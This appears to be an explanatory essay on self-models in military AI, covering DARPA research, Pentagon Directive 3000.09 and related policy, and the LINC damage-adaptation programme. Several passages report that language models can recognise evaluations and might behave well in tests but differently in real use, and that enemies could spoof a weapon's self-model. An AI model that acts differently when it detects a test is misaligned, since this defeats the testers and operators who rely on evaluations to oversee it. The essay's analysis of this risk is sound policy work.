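# Self-models in military AI: why armed forces want them and what risks follow

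## What it means for a machine to have a model of itself

A self-model is a machine's internal representation of some fact about itself, which it uses to predict what will happen or to choose what to do. A robot arm that stores the lengths of its own segments and plans its reach from them has a self-model. So does a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) if it can predict which questions it will get wrong. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds difficult research for the US military, has supported work on self-models since the early 2000s. It does so because aircraft lose parts, sensors degrade and radio links fail, and a machine with no information about its own state carries on as if nothing had happened. Some self-models also worry AI safety researchers, because a system that can tell a test from real use may pass the test and then behave differently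 in the field.

This definition is easy to meet. A battery gauge doesn't meet it, because it only displays a reading, but a drone that reads the gauge and turns for home barely does. Researchers at a 2004 DARPA workshop wanted much more. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri reserved the term "explicit self-awareness" for a system with a full model of its own history, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form that a general reasoning program can use and communicate. They used "self-monitoring" to mean that a system checks and adjusts its internal processes. Operating systems and insects can do this without general reasoning. "Self-explanation" is the ability to recount and justify what the system did.

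John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example of this extra value. A machine may represent that its battery is low, but it may also represent that a sensor has broken and that it therefore might not notice a low battery. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) saw little use in a machine being aware that it is aware, but a good deal of use in statements about what it would or would not notice.

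### Five things a machine can model

An armed reconnaissance drone might be following a convoy when ground fire tears off a wingtip, fog obscures its camera, and its radio link to the operator fails. Its software might contain a model of its body, its competence, its reasoning and goals, its circumstances, or its values and identity, and each of these would affect what the drone does next.

Whether the drone is an autonomous weapon system depends on what its software permits, not on any of these. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted when the department revised its policy, covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The drone meets this definition if it can pick out a truck and attack it after the link fails, but not if it must wait for a person to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed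 out that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observed that agreement on the term remains poor.

A drone with a damaged wing needs to update its body model. Flight software predicts how fast the aircraft will roll when a control surface moves, and those predictions assume an undamaged airframe. A drone that can update its model compares the predicted roll with the roll its gyroscopes measure. If the two keep differing, it fits new values to the model and plans wider turns. Roboticists use "self-modelling" to mean that a robot builds and maintains a representation of its own dynamics in this way. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes the alternative, which is to search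 directly for commands that work without first determining the machine's current condition. Self-modelling copes with larger changes but needs more data, which an aircraft that is losing height may not have time to collect.

The method works, at least in the laboratory. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether a robot's body will occupy a given point in space when its joints are in given positions. The model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace, and it allowed the robot to detect, locate and recover from damage. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent part of a robot arm to imitate damage, and the self-model matched the deformed arm after retraining on new data.

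Fog doesn't damage a drone's airframe, but it changes what the drone can do. A competence estimate is a system's forecast of how likely it is to succeed at a given task under given conditions, such as telling a military truck from a bus in fog. The forecast should be well calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches actual success. For example, about 90 per cent of the identifications to which the drone assigns 90 per cent confidence should be right. Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose the drone identifies vehicles correctly 90 per cent of the time in clear air and 50 per cent of the time in fog, and makes half its identifications in each. If it reported 70 per cent confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its operator could not tell from those reports that it was less accurate in fog.

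Fog may also cause a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. If the software learned from clear-weather images, its identifications and confidence figures will both be less reliable, because both came from those images. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), which announced the agency's CAML programme on competence estimates, describes a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car tells people from objects with 90 per cent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 per cent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. The 99 per cent figure is less certain than it looks, since one error in 100 attempts is statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 5 per cent. And if all the attempts took place in rain, neither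 car's record is much help in predicting how it would perform in fog.

Suppose that an hour ago the drone planned its route on the assumption that the operator would confirm the target by radio. A record of that dependency is a model of the drone's own reasoning. If the radio fails, the software can use the record to find the steps that relied on the radio and redo only those. A self-model can also include goals. Software that represents both "follow the convoy" and "return before the fuel runs out" can detect that the two now conflict and drop one. Monitoring one's own reasoning and changing it in response is called metacognition. It often relies on introspection, a system's access to its own internal states. A drone introspects when it reads its planner's log, but not when it infers from outside evidence, such as its recent flight path, that it must have been heading home.

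*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) calls a system metacognitive if it uses self-models in its interaction with itself, and excludes models of the body. The paper identifies 36 architectures, or overall designs for reasoning systems, that keep records of their own processing. The University of Maryland's Meta-Cognitive Loop is one of the simpler designs that Amir and colleagues described. It detects a departure from expectations, assesses the type of problem and what might fix it, then applies a fix and continues monitoring. Programs that learn by trial and reward tend to recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change, and in one study even a minimal version of the loop significantly improved their performance.

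To interpret the dead radio, the drone needs to know about its wider situation. The silence could come from jamming, a fault, or instructors who cut the link on purpose during an exercise. AI researchers use the term situational awareness for a model's knowledge of what it is and whether people are training it, testing it or using it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a simple probe that instructs the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that replies in German has applied a fact about itself. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one part of situational awareness.

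Military writers use "situational awareness" differently, to mean a pilot's or commander's grasp of who is where and what they are about to do. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025), a book chapter, uses the term this way when it lists situational awareness among the things AI can develop from large quantities of data. "The picture of the battlefield" is a clearer name for it. The drone could have every truck on its map and still not represent the fact that it is a drone on an exercise. An officer who asks a supplier for more situational awareness wants the map, whereas a safety researcher who finds more of it in a language model has found a possible problem.

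Researchers disagree about how much situational awareness, in the AI sense, language models have. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as conflicted, partly because a model that recognises a public benchmark may just have memorised it. But that rating is based on studies from 2024 and 2025. In the newer *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), every model studied internally distinguished evaluation from deployment in at least some of its layers. That is a stronger result, although a model could separate two kinds of text in this way without representing anything about itself.

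Finally, the drone may represent what sort of machine it is and how it tends to act, for instance that it is a reconnaissance aircraft and does not fire without a person's approval. A rule in the software becomes part of a self-model only when the system uses it to predict its own conduct, for example to work out that it will break off before the next village and that another aircraft should take over. There is some evidence that language models acquire such self-models without anybody intending it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe their own tendencies, such as making high-risk decisions or writing insecure code, without being explicitly trained to do so.

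The five do not form a ladder. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proposes one for situational awareness, which starts with a system that can identify itself as an AI. The next rungs are knowledge of its context, its training and the consequences of its outputs for its own future. At the top is "self modeling", where the system predicts its own behaviour and the limits of its reasoning. That order may suit chatbots, but it does not suit a drone, which could have an excellent model of its wing and a fair estimate of its accuracy in fog without representing that it is an AI.

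### Self-models without consciousness

None of this requires the drone to feel anything. Nolte and colleagues use the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two meanings of consciousness. One is experience, such as what it is like to taste something spicy. The other is a representation available for use, such as the statement that the food is spicy, from which a cook may conclude that it needs yoghurt. A self-model needs only the second. The roll rate, the confidence figure and the planner's log are data that other software reads.

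McCarthy held much the same view, writing that a pure sensation of self is "not at all what is needed for AI" and that many aspects of human self-awareness are bugs that engineers should leave out. McCarthy also expected programs to surpass people in one respect, because a program can have access to all of its own memory. Neural networks complicate this, because a program that can read every number in a network still has to work out what the numbers mean. In *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, McCarthy (2004) also noted a mathematical limit: a program can simulate itself for any given number of steps but cannot, in general, work out whether it will ever stop.

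In announcements of military research, "self-aware" usually describes a modest ability. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* both use the word in a headline about CAML, which required only that machines judge how well they could do a task and tell their human partners. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control*, the page for its LINC programme, similarly uses "introspection" for technology that lets vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events nobody predicted at design time.

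### What DARPA hoped for in 2002 and 2004

DARPA became interested in self-models because of problems with ordinary software. In June 2002 it invited proposals for "cognitive systems" that would have "facilities for self-awareness" and be "systems that know what they're doing" (DARPA, 2002). Ronald Brachman, the new director of the agency's Information Processing Technology Office, repeated that last phrase in speeches and articles through the year.

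Brachman and Lemnios (2002), in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, argued that fast processors and cheap memory had led engineers to build systems so large that people could barely understand or maintain them. Each added part could fail or give an intruder a way in. They concluded that systems should take on some responsibility for their own behaviour and upkeep. Such systems would combine reactive processes, deliberative processes that do the reasoning, and reflective processes that capture self-awareness and help the system cope with surprises. The first stage would be software that could help debug itself, and autonomous agents that explain their reasoning would come later. Their military example was an associate for a battlefield commander, which would anticipate the commander's needs and take over administrative work. Progress cannot have been quick, since Brachman was still calling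 computers "creatures of ignorance" in March 2004, according to Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004).

The workshop on self-aware computer systems followed in Washington on 27 and 28 April 2004. It addressed more basic questions about what self-awareness in a machine is, how to implement it and what it is good for. Amir and colleagues hoped for long-lived programs that could determine what they did and did not know, and could repair themselves. In an example they took from McCarthy, a fish cannot review its last swim while at rest, take instruction from a more experienced fish, or think about a better design of fish, but a self-aware swimming robot could do all three.

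They suggested test problems including tutoring, finding an expert on a given topic, poker, and Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players see only their own pieces. None of the listed problems involved weapons, but poker is relevant here because a program that bluffs well has to represent what its opponents believe about its own cards. Such a program uses a self-model to deceive, which in 2004 was treated simply as a useful skill.

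Amir and colleagues also conceded that a system can be adaptive and robust without explicit self-awareness, though many researchers expected that greater robustness would eventually require it. DARPA's 2002 initiative produced something closer to an office assistant. Its flagship programme was the Personalized Assistant that Learns. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) recount how the programme's main project, CALO, led to Siri, which Apple later bought, and to versions for military commanders. Their diagram of CALO includes the words "Self-Aware", in quotation marks, on a box for meta-learning, which is learning how to learn.

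Participants in the 2004 workshop wanted a single model of a machine's abilities, situation, goals and knowledge that the machine could use in general reasoning. Engineers can also build these as separate models. If only a drone's flight controls use its body model, that model gives the drone little means of recognising a test or misleading its owner. Other self-models carry different risks. A machine's confident estimate of its own competence may encourage automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, threatens governability, the requirement that people can detect a system's unintended behaviour and disengage it or switch it off. And if a drone judges itself fit to fire and hits a bus, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because the machine's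 behaviour came between the person and the outcome. Which of the five kinds of self-model do armed forces want, and which of these risks does each kind carry?

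## What military doctrine asks machines to know about themselves

American rules for autonomous weapons require some behaviour that a machine could not produce without a self-model, though they do not mention self-models. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which governs how the US armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and why to send the weapon, without steering it by hand. Once the weapon has gone, it may be the only thing able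 to detect that its wing is damaged or that its time is running out.

### When a weapon has to stop itself

Under the directive, a weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This passage comes closer than any other in the directive to requiring a self-model, because the limits apply to the weapon's own actions and the weapon has to respond when it can't keep to them. If the radio link has failed, the weapon can't get operator input, so it has to stop.

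A very simple self-model is enough to comply with the directive. Suppose a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, is 6 kilometres from a truck with two minutes of permitted time left. At its normal speed of 60 metres a second, it would arrive in 100 seconds, but damage has cut its speed to 45 metres a second, so it needs 133 seconds. A munition with only a clock would set off anyway and break off 600 metres short of the truck. One with an updated body model could calculate at the start that it would arrive too late, and alert the operator while there was still time to choose another target. Both munitions comply, but the second is more useful.

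The "other" limits are harder to meet because they include environmental and operational constraints. If the commander wants only military trucks attacked, for example, fog could make them harder to identify. Engineers could forbid attacks when visibility falls below one kilometre, which requires a fog sensor but no estimate by the system of its own competence. That rule fails in dust, smoke or any other condition the engineers didn't anticipate. A competence estimate covers more conditions but may itself be wrong in unusual ones. The directive lets the designer choose between the two methods.

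The directive also sets no threshold for how confident a weapon must be before it attacks. The drone described earlier was 90 per cent accurate in clear air and 50 per cent accurate in fog. If it attacked only when its estimate of its own accuracy was above 80 per cent, it would hold fire in fog. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it would never fire. The directive rules out never firing as a general solution, because its definition of failure states that minimising risk does not mean "never engaging targets". It leaves the choice of threshold to the people who develop and approve each weapon.

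### Status reports and unintended behaviour

Weapons must also give operators "transparent feedback on system status". A fuel gauge on a screen would meet this requirement, so it doesn't demand self-knowledge. The phrase just before it is more demanding. The interface should be easy for trained operators to understand, "such as by clearly indicating" which actions the system will perform. A drone on a fixed route can do this by displaying the route, but one that replans in flight has to predict its own actions, and the prediction is out of date as soon as the plan changes. However, "such as" makes this only an example, so a designer could satisfy the rule another way.

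The directive requires even less on explanation. It calls for technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel", so people do the explaining. A weapon may explain itself, in the sense used at DARPA's 2004 workshop, but the directive doesn't require it to.

Governability is less clear. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 and that Directive 3000.09 repeats. The department must design AI capabilities to fulfil their intended functions "while possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". There must also be a way to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording leaves open whether the department or the AI must have the ability to detect. If it is the department, a watchful operator with an off switch may be enough. If it is the AI, the system must represent what it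 is supposed to do and compare its own conduct with that representation. This is much harder than checking a clock, because a fault that causes the bad behaviour may also disable the check.

An earlier draft of the principles, proposed in 2019 by an advisory panel called the Defense Innovation Board, explicitly mentioned "human or automated" disengagement. The adopted version dropped those words, so it allows automatic shutdown but doesn't require it. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from two senior Democrats, would assign the role to people. It would have the department deploy AI so that "human operators" can still detect unintended behaviour and intervene to switch the system off. This would work badly for a drone that has lost its communications link, because operators can only detect what reaches their screens.

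The principles have had limited practical effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects did not always follow the guidelines closely, according to a report on the same audit (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

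### Machines that change after testing

A self-model is most useful if it can change, but the directive makes change burdensome. After a weapon's first operational tests, "any further changes to the system" need suitable testing again to check that critical safety features still work. The directive's text doesn't mention learning, but the Congressional Research Service's summary gives the example of a change "due to machine learning" that sends the weapon back for testing. Testers have to identify any new "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status, and may have to study how the weapon behaves in it. If the weapon can now move between states in new ways, they may have to retest the whole system.

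It is unclear how this applies to a drone that refits its body model after losing a wingtip. If the refitted model counts as a change to the system, the drone would need retesting in flight. A more workable reading treats "undamaged" and "adapting to damage" as two states of one approved design. Testers would then damage the drone in many ways before it entered service, and check its behaviour in both states and during the switch between them. The approval would cover the method of adapting and a range within which the model's numbers may change. The directive permits this reading but doesn't state it explicitly.

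A plainer case would be a drone that keeps learning between missions, revising its estimate of its own competence after every flight. On Monday it declines to attack in fog, but after a few lucky identifications its estimate rises, and on Friday it attacks in the same conditions. Its behaviour has changed in a way that matters for safety, and nobody has tested the new version. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the estimate before the drone enters service, but a frozen estimate becomes unreliable when conditions change, for example when the enemy starts painting its trucks differently.

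The directive makes people responsible for adapting a weapon to a changing battlefield. Before the weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The service that owns it must then watch for changes in the environment, the data and the way units use it, all of which can cause distribution shift. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings come to differ substantially from what they approved.

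### Why armed forces want more

Advisers to the Pentagon have asked for more than the directive requires. In its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, wrote that an autonomous system must choose among courses of action using its understanding of "the world, itself, and the situation". The board thought it would be harder to trust a machine that could not monitor its own health or detect that it had left the conditions it was built for. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, made a similar argument in *Autonomous Horizons: The Way Forward* (2019), which called for machines to be proficient, trustworthy and flexible. Trust depended partly on machines being aware of their own state as well as their surroundings, and flexibility included switching between ways of reasoning about a task, which is a form of metacognition.

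Both documents are advice, so a supplier could ignore them and still win approval for a weapon under Directive 3000.09. The 2025 Cambridge book chapter *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, an academic proposal for what metacognition might offer armed forces, is not binding either.

The most common practical motive is lost communications. The Congressional Research Service says the main attraction of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where jamming or distance cuts off the operator. Such a weapon would have to detect faults, such as an iced-over camera, without an operator's help. Speed is another motive. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from its senior review if an operator supervises them and they intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which missiles may arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. Speed is a weaker argument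 for self-models, because a gun with two seconds to fire needs to check that it is working but has little time for elaborate self-assessment.

Armed forces also want one person to supervise many machines. Suppose an operator oversees 20 drones, each of which asks for help every ten minutes, and each request takes a minute to answer. Every minute then brings two minutes of work, so requests pile up. If a good estimate of its own competence lets each drone ask only every 40 minutes, the operator is busy half the time. The rule that a weapon must stop or seek "additional operator input" is therefore workable at scale only if drones can assess themselves well enough to ask when they need help without overwhelming the operator.

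The remaining motives are damage and enemy deception. The directive lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among its causes of failure. A drone uses its estimate of its own position to decide whether it is inside its permitted area, so false satellite signals that shift this estimate by two kilometres could send it to attack a village outside the area. Its self-model would still show it obeying every limit. A better self-model would also include an estimate of how reliable its position is. The drone could compare the satellite position with one calculated from its speed and heading, and treat a growing gap as a sign that one of the two was wrong.

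Self-models are a target as well as a defence. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded US weapons to cause accidents. If a weapon struck civilians in an allied country, US forces could lose their bases there. An enemy that wanted such an accident would have good reason to attack the weapon's self-model, because a self-model that wrongly showed the weapon to be working properly and within its limits would not prompt it to stop.

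### Why they hold back

Commanders also want weapons to behave as they expect. The directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated" against an enemy that adapts, and each assessment a weapon makes of its own condition adds another way it could behave. If ten yes-or-no assessments can each alter its plan, there are 1,024 combinations. Testers can't test all of them in flight, so they have to rely on simulation or on an argument that the assessments don't interact.

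Self-models can be too expensive for cheap weapons. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes its mission as including "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than you do. If a one-way attack drone costs $2,000 and fails a tenth of the time because of damage, each success costs about $2,220. Adding a $500 damage model that halves the failures would raise that to about $2,630, so it would be cheaper to buy more drones. For a $20 million aircraft, the same model would pay for itself many times over. This calculation leaves out the harm from hitting the wrong thing, which could easily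 make the model worthwhile for the cheap drone too.

Approval also takes time. Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives the review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* observed that the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, so it is hard to say how weapons with self-models have fared. Weapons that adapt need more operational testing than others, but testing capacity may shrink. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

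Self-assessment can also affect whether a weapon obeys orders. A weapon that stops because it has left its permitted area is following limits that people set in advance, and few officers would object. But the more a weapon is allowed to judge its own fitness, the more grounds it has for not carrying out an order. From a distance, an officer may not be able to tell whether it stopped because of a cracked wing or a wrong estimate of its own condition. The subject had become sensitive by 2026, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

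### NATO, Britain and China

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its members agreed in 2021, describe governability in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's. Applications must allow for the detection of unintended consequences and for steps such as deactivation when a system misbehaves. NATO adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" but, like the Pentagon, doesn't specify whether a person or the machine does the detecting.

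Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, assigns most of the work to people, including new senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI. The ministry's 2022 ethical principles, which underlie the directive, require regular reliability testing, particularly as systems learn or move into new contexts. These principles come closer than Directive 3000.09 to naming the problem of a machine that learns, but their remedy is much the same, since people retest the system and it need not assess itself.

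The evidence on China is thin. Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare for years and expect weapons to become more autonomous and better at learning. These are forecasts rather than specifications, and they are weak evidence that the People's Liberation Army wants machines that model themselves, since a weapon can learn to recognise tanks without representing anything about itself. The army publishes few of its requirements, so the lack of a public text doesn't show a lack of interest. China's most explicit official wording on weapons that learn is in its diplomatic papers, which serve a different purpose.

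### The revision ordered in June 2026

The American rules may already be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word.

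Robustness is the one property that could raise demand for self-models. The memorandum defines it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Under its narrower 2020 principle of reliability, the Pentagon promises testing only within a system's defined uses. A drone that must perform in conditions its engineers didn't plan for would benefit from a body model that adapts and some estimate of how much its performance has declined. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but the wording, like that of governability, doesn't specify who or what does the monitoring. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. It concerns what developers can do to the system and doesn't require the system to know anything.

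The revised directive is also meant to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This could simply mean software that accepts orders only from authenticated users, or it could mean a system that represents its own place in a hierarchy and works out whose orders take precedence when orders conflict. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals but doesn't define what it means for a machine to respect it.

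Gallego objected to the pace. The letter asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and enemy manipulation, and how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline and, if so, what it changed. By law the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the notice need not be public. Vincent's December account of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare does not mention a new version. Until someone can confirm a revision, the 2023 wording is the safest guide to what the department requires.

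Congress may write some of that wording into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association found that the draft's section on autonomous weapons largely matches the U.S. Senate bill on responsible AI. The draft would require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The target records could become a model of the machine's own reasoning if its software consulted them in flight, but their stated purpose is human oversight.

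The responsible AI bill is weaker than Directive 3000.09 on the duty to stop. The directive requires both a design that keeps engagements within their limits and a fallback for when the weapon can't comply. The bill would have reviewers verify one or the other. Read literally, the bill would require no fallback for a weapon designed to stay within its limits, so the firmest requirement for a self-model in US policy would become optional. That may be a drafting accident, but it would matter most for a damaged weapon, which no longer performs as designed.

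### The self-models that doctrine leaves out

Together, these texts require a weapon to track a few facts about itself, mainly its time, its position and whether it is still within its limits. They permit adaptive body models, competence estimates and metacognition if the weapon passes its tests. In practice, the harder limits are difficult to meet unless the weapon estimates its own competence. The texts barely address what a machine represents about its wider circumstances or its own values.

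The failure to address what a machine knows about its circumstances is the more serious omission. Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on tests, which must be realistic and must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". This assumes that a weapon which behaves well in a realistic test will also do so in use. The assumption is reasonable for a missile, which can't recognise a test range, but less safe for a system built on a language model, given the evidence that such models can often tell an evaluation from real use. The directive neither requires nor forbids this evaluation awareness, and it doesn't require testers to look for it. The White House memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI by early October 2026. These might fill the gap, though parts of them may be classified.

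The directive does not cover many of the systems most likely to have this ability. It exempts cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Its rules on how systems are tested and stopped may therefore not apply to a language model that plans missions or suggests targets from a headquarters, even if commanders act on every suggestion. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that, its rules would for the first time cover software that may be able to recognise a test, and its testers would need a way to find out whether the software had done so.

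## Models of the machine's own body

A body model goes out of date when the body changes, and military vehicles change a lot. The Humvee, a US Army light truck, had a design life of 15 years, but DARPA's *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021) put the planned average age of the fleet at more than 37 years. Over that time, units add armour, antennas and other mission equipment. Each addition changes the limits within which the truck is safe to drive, and combat damage changes them faster.

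DARPA announced its Learning Introspective Control programme (LINC) in August 2021 to deal with both. John-Francis Mergen, who managed it, wanted a vehicle in this position to "figure out what is still feasible, alert the operator" and then help the operator carry on.

A LINC vehicle infers its condition from how it moves, much as a driver notices a flat tyre from the pull on the steering wheel. The model covers the vehicle's motors, tracks and weight, but not its reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Peraton Labs to help develop artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2023) incorrectly described the programme as helping computers examine their own decision-making, which would be metacognition.

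### From a command to a new limit

The vehicle begins by driving around and recording how it responds to commands. From these records the software fits a model that predicts what the sensors should read next. It then keeps subtracting the prediction from the real reading:

e = y − f(x, u)

Here x is the vehicle's present state, such as its speed and tilt, and u is the command it has just received. The learned model f predicts the sensor reading from x and u, and y is the actual reading. The difference, e, called the residual, is the part of the vehicle's behaviour that the model didn't predict. One large residual means little, because a stone under a wheel can cause it. If the residuals stay large and in the same direction, something about the vehicle or the ground has probably changed.

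Suppose a small robot has tracks 0.4 metres apart, and its operator commands 1 metre a second on both. The model predicts a forward speed of 1 metre a second and no turning, but the sensors measure 0.65 metres a second and a turn to the right of about 100 degrees a second. The residual is −0.35 metres a second in speed and about 100 degrees a second in turning. If neither track is slipping, the only track speeds that fit both measurements are 1 metre a second on the left and 0.3 on the right, so the right track is running at 30 per cent of its commanded speed.

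Once the software has included that 30 per cent in its model, it can drive straight by commanding a higher speed from the right track than from the left. It also has to lower the robot's limits. If the maximum command for either track is 2 metres a second, the right track now reaches only 0.6, so the robot can't drive straight any faster than that.

The last step is to tell the operator, who will otherwise keep pushing the joystick forward without knowing why the machine doesn't respond. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), made this a separate research area. According to the solicitation, existing diagnostic displays help people repair a machine but don't help them drive it. A LINC display might show the driver that turning the wheel by 90 degrees will still produce a controllable turn. It should also show how accurately the software is modelling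 what is happening, which matters most in the first moments after damage, when the old model is wrong and the new one isn't ready.

### A truck with a mast

One of DARPA's examples is a truck that becomes unstable after someone mounts a dish antenna on its bed. On a side slope, a truck tips when its centre of gravity moves out past its downhill wheels. The tangent of the tipping angle equals half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. If that half-distance and the height are both 0.9 metres, the truck tips at 45 degrees. Adding half a tonne of mast and antenna, centred 4.2 metres above the ground, to a five-tonne truck with these dimensions raises its centre of gravity to 1.2 metres and reduces the tipping angle to about 37 degrees.

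The mast also makes the truck easier to roll over in a fast bend. On flat ground, the same ratio gives the sideways acceleration at which the truck rolls over, and the mast lowers it from 1 g to 0.75 g. If the tyres grip up to 0.8 g, the original truck would skid before it tipped, but the truck with the mast tips first, so the driver gets no skid as a warning.

The manual still gives 45 degrees. A mechanic could work out the new figure in the depot, but on the road only an updated self-model will show it. If the old model predicts a lean of 3 degrees on a gentle bend and the sensors measure 4.4, the mast would explain the reading, because lean depends roughly on the truck's weight multiplied by the height of its centre of gravity. But 2.3 tonnes of extra cargo, packed so that the centre of gravity stayed where it was, would produce the same reading, and that truck would still tip at 45 degrees.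 To tell the two apart, the software needs another measurement, such as acceleration. For the same thrust, the truck accelerates about 9 per cent less than before with the mast, and about 32 per cent less with the cargo.

DARPA calls this cross-sensor data inference. Every bidder had to offer it, along with ways to regain control and recalculate operating limits. To make the problem realistic, DARPA planned to mount a water tank on each test robot and drain it by remote control during a run. The teams were not to use cameras to judge the state of the load, so their software had to infer it from how the robot moved.

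### What LINC paid for

The solicitation offered up to $24 million over 48 months for the work on learning control. The first phase was to last 18 months and cost up to $10.3 million, and the other two were to last 15 months each and cost up to $8.4 million and $5.3 million. The operator displays had a separate competition. One contractor, Peraton Labs, won a $9.3 million LINC contract in November 2022, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics.

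Testing began on the GVR-BOT, an Army version of the PackBot tracked robot that weighs about 9 kilograms without its batteries. The plan then moved to something like an electric pick-up truck with a large water tank in the back, and finally to a military system of similar complexity. Besides draining the tank, the organisers could load a robot unevenly, switch off sensors or change how strongly its motors responded. They scored each run on its time and the number of upsets or failures. Teams learned the dimensions of the course before practice exercises but not before the test that ended each phase, which made it harder to tune a robot to one track.

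### The robot trials

The trials on the small robots took place at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2023. *MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller that a team from the California Institute of Technology entered. Without waiting for an alarm, the controller adjusts four numbers twenty times a second. They represent how strongly each of two commands (for forward speed and for turning) affects each of the robot's two motions.

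A person drove the robot by joystick through a narrow chicane while the organisers secretly weakened its tracks. With the controller on, the gap between intended and actual forward speed shrank by 42 per cent, and the gap in turning speed by 19 per cent. Across all four courses, which included a slippery ramp and wooden wedges, the gap shrank by 33 to 64 per cent for forward speed and by 19 to 46 per cent for turning speed.

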